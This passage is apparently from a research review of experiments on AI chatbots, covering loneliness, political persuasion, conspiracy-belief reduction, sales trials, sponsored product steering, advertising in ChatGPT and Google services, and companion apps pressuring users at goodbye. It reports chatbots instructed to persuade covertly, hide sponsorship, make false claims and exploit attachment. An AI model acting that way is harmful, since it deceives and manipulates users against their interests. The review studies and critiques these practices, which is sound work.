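| Warm Llama | UK adults | 20 chats of 5–10 minutes | Cold Llama | None detected |
| ChatGPT | 981 volunteers | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | ChatGPT with another voice or topic | None detected |
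| Replika | 183 volunteers | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Word games | None detected |
| Sam | First-semester students | Daily messages for 14 days | A journal, or a fellow student | Same as the journal, worse than the student |
| Companion app | Adults online | 15 minutes a day for 7 days | The same people just before each chat | Relief that did not build up |

Studies that find short-term relief from loneliness are consistent with those that find no lasting change, because a person can feel less lonely right after a chat and be just as lonely a month later. Warm chatbots did no better than cold ones, but both might help or harm equally, so this comparison cannot show whether chatbots as such have an effect. However, chatbots had no lasting advantage over journaling or word games, which makes a large benefit shared by both versions unlikely for people like these participants.

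The findings on whether people come to want AI companionship are harder to reconcile. Kirk and colleagues found that a warm chatbot made people more inclined to seek it, but most of Replika's new users dropped the app within weeks, and few students kept talking to Sam. Guingrich and Graziano relied on what people reported doing, which is better evidence about habit than stated intentions, although they had far fewer participants and no cold version of Replika for comparison. A moderate reading is that warmth slightly raises the desire for companionship, but not enough to keep most participants coming back once they are no longer paid.

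All these trials involved little chatbot use. Kirk's participants spent at most about three and a half hours with their chatbot over the month, and Guingrich and Graziano's minimum was the same total. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night exceeds that on the second night. The trials are good evidence about light use over a few weeks. The only evidence about two hours a night for two years comes from surveys and personal accounts, which make it hard to tell cause from effect.

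The volunteers also differed from committed users. They joined a study for pay and were randomly assigned a chatbot, whereas people who install a companion app usually want one. Kirk's participants could press a button to report harm during any conversation, and they used it only for technical faults. That is reassuring about the typical person but is weak evidence about rare, severe harm. If a warm chatbot made one user in a thousand severely dependent, a trial with 800 people on the warm versions would have a 45% chance of including no such case. At that rate, an app with 20 million users would have 20,000 cases.

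## Whether friendliness or information makes a chatbot persuasive

People agree more readily to requests from someone they like, as the psychologist Robert Cialdini observed. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats trust and rapport as one way AI might persuade. If that is right, an operator could use people's attachment to a chatbot to change their beliefs or votes. But a language model can also produce facts faster than any person and tailor its arguments to what it knows about the user. Researchers have tested facts and tailoring on tens of thousands of people, but have tested rapport much less.

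### Facts, training and personal data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about politics. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The models argued for 707 positions. The researchers varied the models' size, training, instructions and access to personal information, and compared participants' final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

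| What changed | Shift in opinion without it | Extra shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing used to train the model | 10.6 points | +1.6 |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| The same (commercial models) | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 8.5 | +0.4 |

The effect of model size is the least certain, because larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive than smaller ones. Later training can matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the gain predicted from a hundred times more computing power.

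The personal information included people's age, gender, party and reasons for their original opinion, and no way of using it added more than one point. Tailoring may still help during the conversation, since a model can answer a user's objections without knowing anything about her in advance. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a fixed 200-word message did.

Friendlier techniques did poorly. Deep canvassing, which relies on sustained, respectful conversation, persuaded people less than the simple instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". The most successful instructions produced the largest number of checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, Lin and colleagues ran experiments during election seasons in Canada and Poland and similarly found that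 chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when they could not use facts.

Some of the chatbots' factual claims were false. Overall, 81% of the claims passed an automated check that the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers. But when the instructions for one version of GPT-4o stressed information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them false (30%), while the average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6, about one of them false (16%).

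The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

### Paid human persuaders

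*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared persuasive messages by models with those by people. The difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Some experiments with live conversation had been more favourable to the models. One of them, the GPT-4 debate experiment of Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), suggested that chatbots could match or beat ordinary people.

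In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the human persuaders a better chance. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

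| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to the debaters' speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13.9 |

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When it was forced to write like a debater, the AI made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters. The meta-analysis may have found no difference because the human and machine messages in its studies contained similar amounts of information.

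Limiting the AI also made participants feel less understood, by 6.8 points out of 100, so the experiment did not perfectly isolate the effect of facts. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much. Among the human persuaders, those who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

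Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then argued against those reasons. Belief fell substantially, and the reduction persisted at a two-month follow-up.

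The same researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports that average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, while people who chatted about something unrelated moved by only 1.4 points. In the treated group, 23.1% started on the "true" side of the scale and ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the others. The conversation therefore moved about 22 more people in every hundred across the midpoint.

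Boissin and colleagues (2025) found similar reductions when participants believed they were talking to a human expert, so people were not simply deferring to a machine. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a 2026 review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg that puts the average reduction across nine trials at 0.45 standard deviations. The participants in *Just the Facts* were online volunteers, who may be easier to persuade than the most committed believers.

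Costello and colleagues also ran the most direct test of rapport against facts, by removing possible causes of the effect one at a time. When they told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, it built much less rapport, yet belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in that experiment's standard version (10.9). When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it built as much rapport as usual and made more appeals to empathy, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the full conversation's effect.

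Friendliness was not necessary for persuasion, but rapport might still have contributed a few points, because the comparisons could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points.

### Warmth, memory and long acquaintance

Experiments that vary warmth usually measure trust or reliance instead of political beliefs. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes one in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites evidence that warm and competent chatbots are better at persuading people to donate to charity, but this doesn't show how much of the effect is due to warmth.

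Closeness can also grow without much personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a model on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model had access to earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and others had neither. People's sense of closeness depended more on repeated contact than on the information the model had about them. The study did not test whether people who felt closer to the model would adopt political views it expressed.

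Velez and colleagues ran the longest test of covert persuasion. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot at the end.

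The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved about 21 more people in every hundred to the side it argued for. The covert persuasion would have moved about one, which could be due to chance.

The assistant had few opportunities to raise the subject. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject. This rarity does not fully explain the result, because users whose conversations offered more opportunities heard the arguments more than twice as often and were no more persuaded. The remarks were also short, totaling 54 words in a typical conversation where the subject came up, compared with 212 in the open argument.

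The covert effect was larger among users who already trusted the assistant (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but a gap that size could easily arise by chance. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, though the effect was still large among those with little trust. Trust was not randomly assigned in either comparison, so both are only suggestive.

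Repeated contact does not always make a chatbot more persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude was better than paid human persuaders at talking people into both right and wrong quiz answers, but its influence declined over repeated interactions while the humans' did not.

### What a trusted companion could add

Settling the question would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to a long relationship with either a warm or a cold companion, then has both companions make the same political argument. None of these experiments did that. A chatbot that people meet for a single session has little to offer except arguments, so it is unsurprising that arguments account for most of the persuasion. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year might accept a claim from it without asking for evidence, because its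 earlier advice was good.

A companion also has far more time to persuade. If a user talks to it for two hours every night, it can wait until she complains about her rent and then argue at length about housing policy. Attachment could therefore increase persuasion simply by leading to more conversations, even if each one were no more persuasive than one with a stranger. The voters in the eight-week experiment used their assistant for tasks such as planning trips, and most had no reason to discuss politics with it for long.

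Friendship may matter more for actions than for opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that the persuaders and participants in their own study were all strangers. They also cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act. A user might sign a petition to please her companion chatbot even if she remains unconvinced by it.

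But a companion chatbot that campaigns also risks losing its users' trust and loyalty. Users of the covertly persuasive assistant were somewhat more likely to call it biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. An operator that wants both loyal users and political influence may have to trade some of one for the other.

### Honest persuasion and exploitation

Listeners cannot be relied on to check a persuader's accuracy, even though it is an obvious way to separate honest persuasion from exploitation. In the contests with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. Labelling messages as AI-written does not solve this. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which messages moved support for a policy by 9.74 points on average,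 and saying that an AI had written them made no significant difference.

Accurate claims can also mislead if the chatbot leaves out the other side. A chatbot arguing for basic income could describe every benefit correctly and never mention the cost. Someone checking its honesty would therefore need to look at what it omitted as well as what it said.

Another test is whether persuasion still works when people know its purpose, and the conspiracy conversations largely pass it. When Costello and colleagues told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than when they didn't. The assistant in the eight-week experiment deliberately hid its aim, which makes it manipulative under Susser and colleagues' account.

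Researchers can also ask people afterwards whether they stand by the change. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this with shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. The share who kept the book they had chosen fell by about five percentage points after they learned the chatbot had been promoting certain titles. A political version of this study should also tell people which claims were false and what the chatbot left out, because someone who still believes a false claim will naturally endorse the opinion it produced.

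Researchers studying a companion app could also test the same arguments from an unfamiliar chatbot. Suppose a widower's companion persuades him to oppose a new chatbot law that would cost the companion's operator money. If the unfamiliar chatbot would not have persuaded him, the companion succeeded because he trusted it, and the operator gained from that trust. Whether that is exploitation depends on whether the law would have protected him.

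## Chatbots in sales and customer service

Purchases are easier to measure than opinions, and randomized experiments clearly show that chatbots can sell. The experiments give weaker evidence about why people buy and whether they benefit from their purchases.

### Telling customers that the caller is a machine

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), the best-known early experiment, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive tightly structured sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not reveal they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots revealed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to about a fifth of the level without disclosure.

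Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it had sold well to people who did not know. Telling customers that they were talking to a machine, known as AI disclosure, did less damage if it came later in the call or if the customer had used AI before. A company that cared only about sales would therefore have delayed disclosure as long as it could.

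The penalty may well be smaller today, because far more people have used AI. Answering an unexpected call from a bank's chatbot is also different from opening a chat window on a shop's website to ask a question. The two large retail trials that came later did not randomly vary whether customers were told they were talking to an AI, so they do not measure how much of the penalty remains.

### A chatbot in place of no answer

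Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven experiments on a large international shopping platform. One involved 44,614 customers who contacted the platform with a question before buying. A third received the platform's usual automatic message that customer service was unavailable. The rest got a chatbot based on a language model.

Sales per customer were 16.3% higher with the chatbot because more people bought something. About 7.3% of the people who got the chatbot made a purchase, compared with 6.0% of the others, while the average order size did not reliably change.

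Comparing a chatbot with no service may overstate its benefit, because customers who learn that nobody will answer them may leave in annoyance. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human staff, and it did about as well. A chatbot that could pass difficult cases to a person raised sales by 25% over no service and by 11.5% over human staff alone, though the 11.5% increase could more easily be due to chance.

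Customers who had used the chatbot did not return more products, and their ratings were unchanged or slightly better. Across the experiments, new and infrequent customers responded most. They have the most to learn from a good answer, but they may also be the easiest to persuade. The platform did not share the conversations, so Fang and colleagues could not separate the effect of information from that of persuasion. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform during the project, and a third worked for it.

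The platform's other uses of AI had smaller effects. Better interpretation of search queries raised sales by 2.9%, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1%. In another experiment, AI wrote nearly 2.7 million different phone notifications to replace some of the roughly 2,000 that staff had written. The new notifications did not reliably raise sales, although only about 40% of the people assigned to get them received one. Most of the 16.3% increase probably came from answering questions that had previously gone unanswered.

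### The trial on 100 websites

Fang and colleagues tested a chatbot built to answer questions, whereas Tannenbaum trained one to sell and compared it with a general-purpose model that had the same chat window, tools and filters. He first trained his model, Javo, to write the seller's next message, using 1.65 million examples from real sales conversations. He then trained it on 190,000 pairs of replies, one more successful than the other. Finally, he used another 34,000 examples to train it to keep to a shop's prices and policies, and to hand customers to a person if they asked.

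That last step lowered the model's score in a simulated sales test only slightly, from 7.13 out of 10 without the 34,000 examples to 7.01 with them. On a separate test of following a store's policies, it raised the share of tasks completed from 58% to 73%.

The field trial ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026 and randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors. About 2.6 million saw no chatbot, 5.6 million could talk to Javo, and 5.7 million could talk to the general model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. On 20 of the sites, another 0.9 million visitors could chat with the sites' own staff. Both chatbots introduced themselves as AI.

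| Javo compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% |
| The general model | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% |
| The general model | Share of chatting visitors who became customers | +21.6% |
| Human staff | Share of chatting visitors who became customers | 11.26% against 11.20% |

People counted as customers if they bought or booked something, or became a serious prospect for a business such as a financial adviser. Customers rated Javo 4.42 out of 5 and the human staff 4.43. They returned 4.0% of orders on sites with Javo and 4.1% without a chatbot. There were 0.18 complaints per 1,000 visitors with Javo and 0.20 without a chatbot.

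Javo's conversations also resembled those of a competent shop assistant. In 82% of them, it asked what the customer needed before recommending anything, compared with 81% for human staff and 61% for the general model. If the figures are right, a chatbot that says it is a chatbot can now sell about as well as ordinary staff, for a small fraction of the cost.

### Checking the trial's arithmetic

Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that sells Javo, and he is the paper's only author. He does not claim to have registered the study or obtained independent statistical review or outside ethics approval. In the comparison with human staff, the plan accepts a shortfall of up to 10%, while the results apply a limit of 7%. Javo meets both limits, so this change is harmless, but without registration readers have only the company's word that it made no other changes.

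The revenue figures are harder to accept, because they do not fit together well. Suppose the sites earned $100 from a given number of visitors without a chatbot. With Javo they earned $110. If that was 16.9% more than they earned with the general model, the general model brought in:

$110 / 1.169 = $94.10

So it would have earned the sites about 6% less than having no chatbot. Poor quality seems unlikely to explain this, because the chatbot had access to the catalogue and instructions from an experienced sales trainer, and Fang and colleagues found a large gain from a chatbot built in 2023.

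The two comparisons should cover the same 85 websites, because the other 15 of the 100 only collect enquiries and have no sales revenue to measure. A difference in sites therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap, as it might if the general model had done badly on hotel sites that the comparison with no chatbot left out. The published visitor numbers also give no sign of a smaller sample. They are 8.2 million for Javo and no chatbot and 11.3 million for Javo and the general model, which are the totals for all 100 sites. It is unclear why these totals were used, since the revenue figures should exclude visitors to the other 15.

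The analysis also gives each site a weight, and the weights may differ between the two comparisons. This could shift the averages a little, but Javo's effect varied only modestly from site to site, and weighting by visitors gives the same 10.0%. Chance could shift the estimate more. If the two margins of error are treated as independent, the general model's true effect on revenue could be anywhere from a 12% loss to a 0.5% gain. It may have made no difference, but these figures are hard to reconcile with an increase of several percent.

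A second calculation suggests that the 16.9% figure is the wrong one. The two chat windows were identical until a visitor wrote something, so the choice of model could affect only the 8% who did. Javo turned 21.6% more of them into customers. For this to raise revenue from all visitors by 16.9%, the people who chatted must have accounted for about 78% of all revenue (16.9 / 21.6), unless Javo also got them to place larger orders. Under Tannenbaum's planning assumptions, they made about 29% of purchases, which would make the overall gain about 6%. He had predicted a gain of 1% to 4%.

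A gain of 6% would put the general model about 4% above no chatbot, which is much more believable, so the 16.9% is the most doubtful number in the trial. The 10.0% is consistent with what Fang and colleagues found, but someone without a stake in the product needs to replicate it before a shop relies on it.

### Steering readers to sponsored books

Customers can be expected to know that a shop's chatbot sells for the shop. In sponsored steering, a chatbot guides users toward products that someone has paid to promote or has instructed it to promote. Salvi and colleagues tested this on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

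The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Someone who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The table shows the results for the five groups. The last column is the change in how many people preferred their book to a $1 bonus once they learned what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored.

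| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book after being told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
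| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

Chatbots instructed to persuade led about 39 more people in every hundred to choose a sponsored book than a search engine did. Without that instruction, the chatbots did not differ reliably from the search engine. The five models were about equally persuasive.

The chatbots mostly used ordinary sales tactics and rarely invented claims outright. They praised the sponsored books, linked them to the reader's tastes and wrote 67 more words about them than about the others. They also described the alternatives flatly or attached warnings to them. For example, a chatbot might call one novel a perfect match for someone who loves the sea and give the next a single dull sentence. Making the alternatives look worse was the best predictor of success, ahead of praising the sponsored book, though the researchers did not randomly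 assign these tactics.

Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, as most people did. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and 14.6% of those who used the version that hid its aim. Those who noticed usually named the right books. The chatbot that hid its aim was less persuasive because it had to treat the alternatives more fairly, but it still steered far more people than the search engine did.

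The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that such labels are insufficient, and the results support this, since people who saw the labels still chose sponsored products 55.5% of the time. The evidence that labels have no effect is weaker, because the margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points and the researchers recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one instead of assigning people to the groups at random. Some models also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, which a label can hardly prevent.

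Before learning about the sponsorship, between 30.3% and 38.7% of people in each group kept their book rather than taking the dollar, with no reliable differences between the groups. In the three persuasion groups, roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up once they knew. Between about 25% and 34% of each of these groups still kept it.

Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. It may also show how little people had to lose. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar, so most can't have cared much which book they got. In the chatbot versions, the sponsored book was also one of the five that best matched the reader's request, so someone steered from one suitable thriller to another lost almost nothing. The same technique could cost a person choosing a mortgage thousands of dollars, although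 she would probably also ask more questions.

### Higher spending and unnoticed advertisements

An earlier experiment found that people who notice steering may follow it anyway. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had people choose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. Of the participants, 39% did not notice the steering. It also worked on those who did, though somewhat less well. However, the participants were not spending real money.

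Zac and Gal, in an article for ProMarket, describe an experiment in which they gave 265 participants €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, and others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items. People with a chatbot spent more than those using search, and those with the steering version spent over a euro more on average. One chatbot asked a participant who wanted a black T-shirt, "wouldn't you want to go for something that feels a little more premium?"

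The more expensive clothes did not have better customer ratings. Ratings are a crude measure of quality, since they may not distinguish a shirt that lasts from one that loses its shape in the wash. But the researchers identified a likely reason for the extra spending. Amazon's search favours items that sell well, whereas the chatbots favoured established brands, which can charge more because of their names. A chatbot can therefore make shopping more expensive even if nobody has paid for its recommendations.

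Participants who used a chatbot also reported less trust than those who used search, and found the task harder. The chatbot mostly selected which shirts they saw, and their higher spending can't be explained by their coming to trust it as a friend.

In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) asked 179 people to do everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that put undisclosed advertisements in its answers, or one that labelled the advertisements. If a user wanted a diet and exercise plan, for example, the chatbot might recommend a particular calorie-counting app. Half of those who received advertisements said they noticed no advertising language. The advertisements made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, yet many participants preferred it and found it friendlier and more helpful.

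Newspapers have long sold "native" advertisements, which look like articles. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) calls the chatbot version "generated native advertising" and tests whether software that detects it still works when the style of the advertisements changes. These advertisements are harder to skip than a box beside an article, because a reader who skips a product recommendation in the middle of an exercise plan loses part of the plan.

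Users have one simple defence, which is to ask the chatbot for a table of their options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently encouraged it. The new tests added a short request from the user. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table shows the two fares side by side, which makes the more expensive flight much harder to justify. However, the tests did not measure what people bought, and a traveller who trusts the first answer has no reason to ask for a table.

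### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's services

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they appear to adults on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, in a labelled space below the answer. OpenAI has also been testing some that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. The choice of advertisement works roughly as follows:

1. The advertising system estimates the topic of the conversation and what the user wants.
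2. It compares this with each advertisement's text and web page, and with the advertiser's instructions about whom to reach.
3. If the user has left personalisation on, it may also use past chats, memory and her reactions to earlier advertisements.
4. If several advertisements qualify, it ranks them by factors that include relevance and how much each advertiser has bid.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what users want over several messages and runs the ad auctions. OpenAI states that this system is separate from the model that writes the answers, and that advertisers cannot influence those answers or read people's chats. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the free plan can avoid ads by accepting fewer messages and features.

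On paper, ChatGPT's advertising is less like the persuasive book chatbot than the version that put sponsored books first and described them neutrally, which hardly changed what people chose. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising reached an annual rate of $1 billion within 200 days, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October. But the neutral format may be a commercial weakness. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that advertising agencies had been saying they saw no results from the ads. If ads below the answers sell little, advertisers will have a reason to ask for a place inside the answers.

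Under OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, no advertisement should appear in a conversation that shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, or a real person's grief, loneliness or serious money trouble. This is one of the few commercial rules aimed directly at the exploitation of attachment. Applying it requires a judgement about each conversation, and a passing reference to one of these subjects does not necessarily rule out advertisements. For example, a woman who asks for black shoes and briefly mentions her father's funeral might or might not see one.

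Memory makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT on Monday that he is lonely, and on Tuesday asks for holiday ideas. Under the rule, Monday's conversation should carry no ads. OpenAI says on its help page that past chats can influence which ads he sees on Tuesday, but doesn't say whether the system leaves out chats like Monday's. A group tour might be just what he needs, and an advertiser might pay well to reach people who don't want to travel alone.

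Google places advertisements closer to the answers. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced it would extend advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, to ten more countries and show them after follow-up questions in the United States. Google promises to label them clearly. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single answer with four sponsored placements. According to *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce* (Adam, 2026), Google builds these from product data that shops supply, so advertisers do not write them. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that Google also plans to advertise in its Gemini app and use conversations to recognise when someone may want to buy.

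Some chatbots can now also make purchases. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, writes that American users can have Gemini telephone businesses in all but five states and pay by card. It pays with tokens from Visa and Mastercard, which are numbers used in place of the real card number.

A buying agent could protect people from sales talk, because it can compare fifty fares without getting tired or feeling rude for refusing an offer. But it could also make steering harder to notice. The T-shirt buyers in Zac and Gal's experiment at least saw prices before they paid. Someone who asks an agent to book the best flight under $400 may see only the $390 flight it booked and never learn that another was available for $210.

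### Telling help from steering

A recommendation can be sponsored and still be good advice. An auditor can test whether a sponsor has changed a chatbot's recommendation by sending the same request many times, with and without the sponsor's instructions, and comparing the answers. If they differ, the auditor can then compare what the customer gets for her money in each case.

Suppose the woman with the sore knee asks a general chatbot to recommend an insole, and a manufacturer has paid for its product to be mentioned. If the chatbot would have recommended that insole anyway, the manufacturer has wasted its money and she has lost nothing. If the payment moved her from one good £15 insole to another, she has lost very little, though a rival manufacturer has lost a sale. If it moved her to a £40 insole that works no better, she has overpaid by £25 to someone else's benefit. The book experiment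 mostly produced cases of the second kind, and the sponsored flights are examples of the third.

A customer can't run this test herself, because she has only one conversation and does not see the chatbot's instructions. Her behaviour afterwards would not reveal much either. A traveller who never learns of the cheaper flight has no reason to complain, and the more expensive one still gets him there. Tannenbaum and Fang and colleagues both report steady return rates, so their chatbots probably did not push many people into purchases they quickly regretted, but people may still have overpaid. Fang and colleagues add that some unhappy customers keep a product because sending it back is too much trouble.

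In all these experiments, the chatbot was a stranger or a tool, so the results show how much a chatbot can steer people who have no relationship with it. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated contact might make the steering more effective or make people sceptical.

### Refunds, complaints and requests for a person

Chatbots also deal with customers who have already paid, and whose interests can differ sharply from the company's. A customer with a broken kettle wants her money back, while the company may want her to stay a customer, calm down or give up, preferably without taking up an employee's time.

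One of Fang and colleagues' experiments dealt with chargebacks, in which a customer asks for a card payment to be reversed. Sellers on the platform had left more than half of these disputes unanswered. A handful of outsourced workers stepped in, but they could prepare a proper defence in only a few cases and used templates for the rest. When an AI agent replaced them, sellers' success rate in contesting claims rose by 15%.

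This helps an honest seller whose customer falsely says that a parcel never came, but it hurts a customer whose parcel really didn't. The figure doesn't separate the two kinds of case, and it comes from the platform's own analysts, who did not report whether it was statistically significant. Customers had probably won some disputes because nobody had time to argue with them. An operator with a chatbot always has time, but the customer still has to write her own side unless she uses a chatbot too.

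A second service experiment raises fewer concerns, because the AI translated between customers and human agents, who could still decide to help. About 200,000 customers who did not speak English contacted the platform, whose agents in the Philippines answered in English. Giving the agents live AI translation raised customers' reported satisfaction by 5.2%, again by the platform's own count.

Using a chatbot to calm an angry customer is more delicate. Tannenbaum cites work by Crolic and colleagues (2022) showing that a chatbot's design affects customers' anger when service fails. A soothing reply is kind if the refund is on its way, but if the company doesn't intend to pay, it may only make the customer less likely to insist. Customers could give the same score in both cases if surveyed straight after the chat, so it would be better to measure whether the company solved the problem within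 a week.

The same goes for chatbots that try to keep customers from leaving. When a customer wants to cancel, a mobile phone company's chatbot might help her by finding a cheaper plan, or it might ask for her reasons five times until she gives up. Either would count as retaining a customer. None of these trials tested this kind of chatbot.

Tannenbaum's rules for auditing conversations cover some of this behaviour. A chatbot violates them if it repeatedly deflects a customer who has asked to talk to a person, or makes a third offer after she has said she is just browsing. Human auditors checked thousands of conversations for such violations, but the published safety results don't include a rate for either.

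## How companies can use attachment once it exists

The shopping trials tested chatbots on customers who barely knew them. A companion app's user may have talked to the same character every night for a year, which gives the operator powers that a shop lacks. The operator can make the user feel bad about logging off, charge for more closeness, or change the companion or shut it down. Good experiments have tested only the pressure to stay. Evidence about charging comes mostly from product designs and revenue figures, and evidence about changing a companion comes from observing companies that have done it.

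### Pressure to stay

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched conversations with three chatbots for 60 common farewells, from "goodbye" to "ttyl". They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general-purpose chatbot, and in about 12% of those with each of the other two, the wellness app Flourish and a companion built for research. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and among some of the longest, more than half did. Operators can therefore treat a goodbye as a sign that someone is about to leave, and the people who talk most are the most likely to say it.

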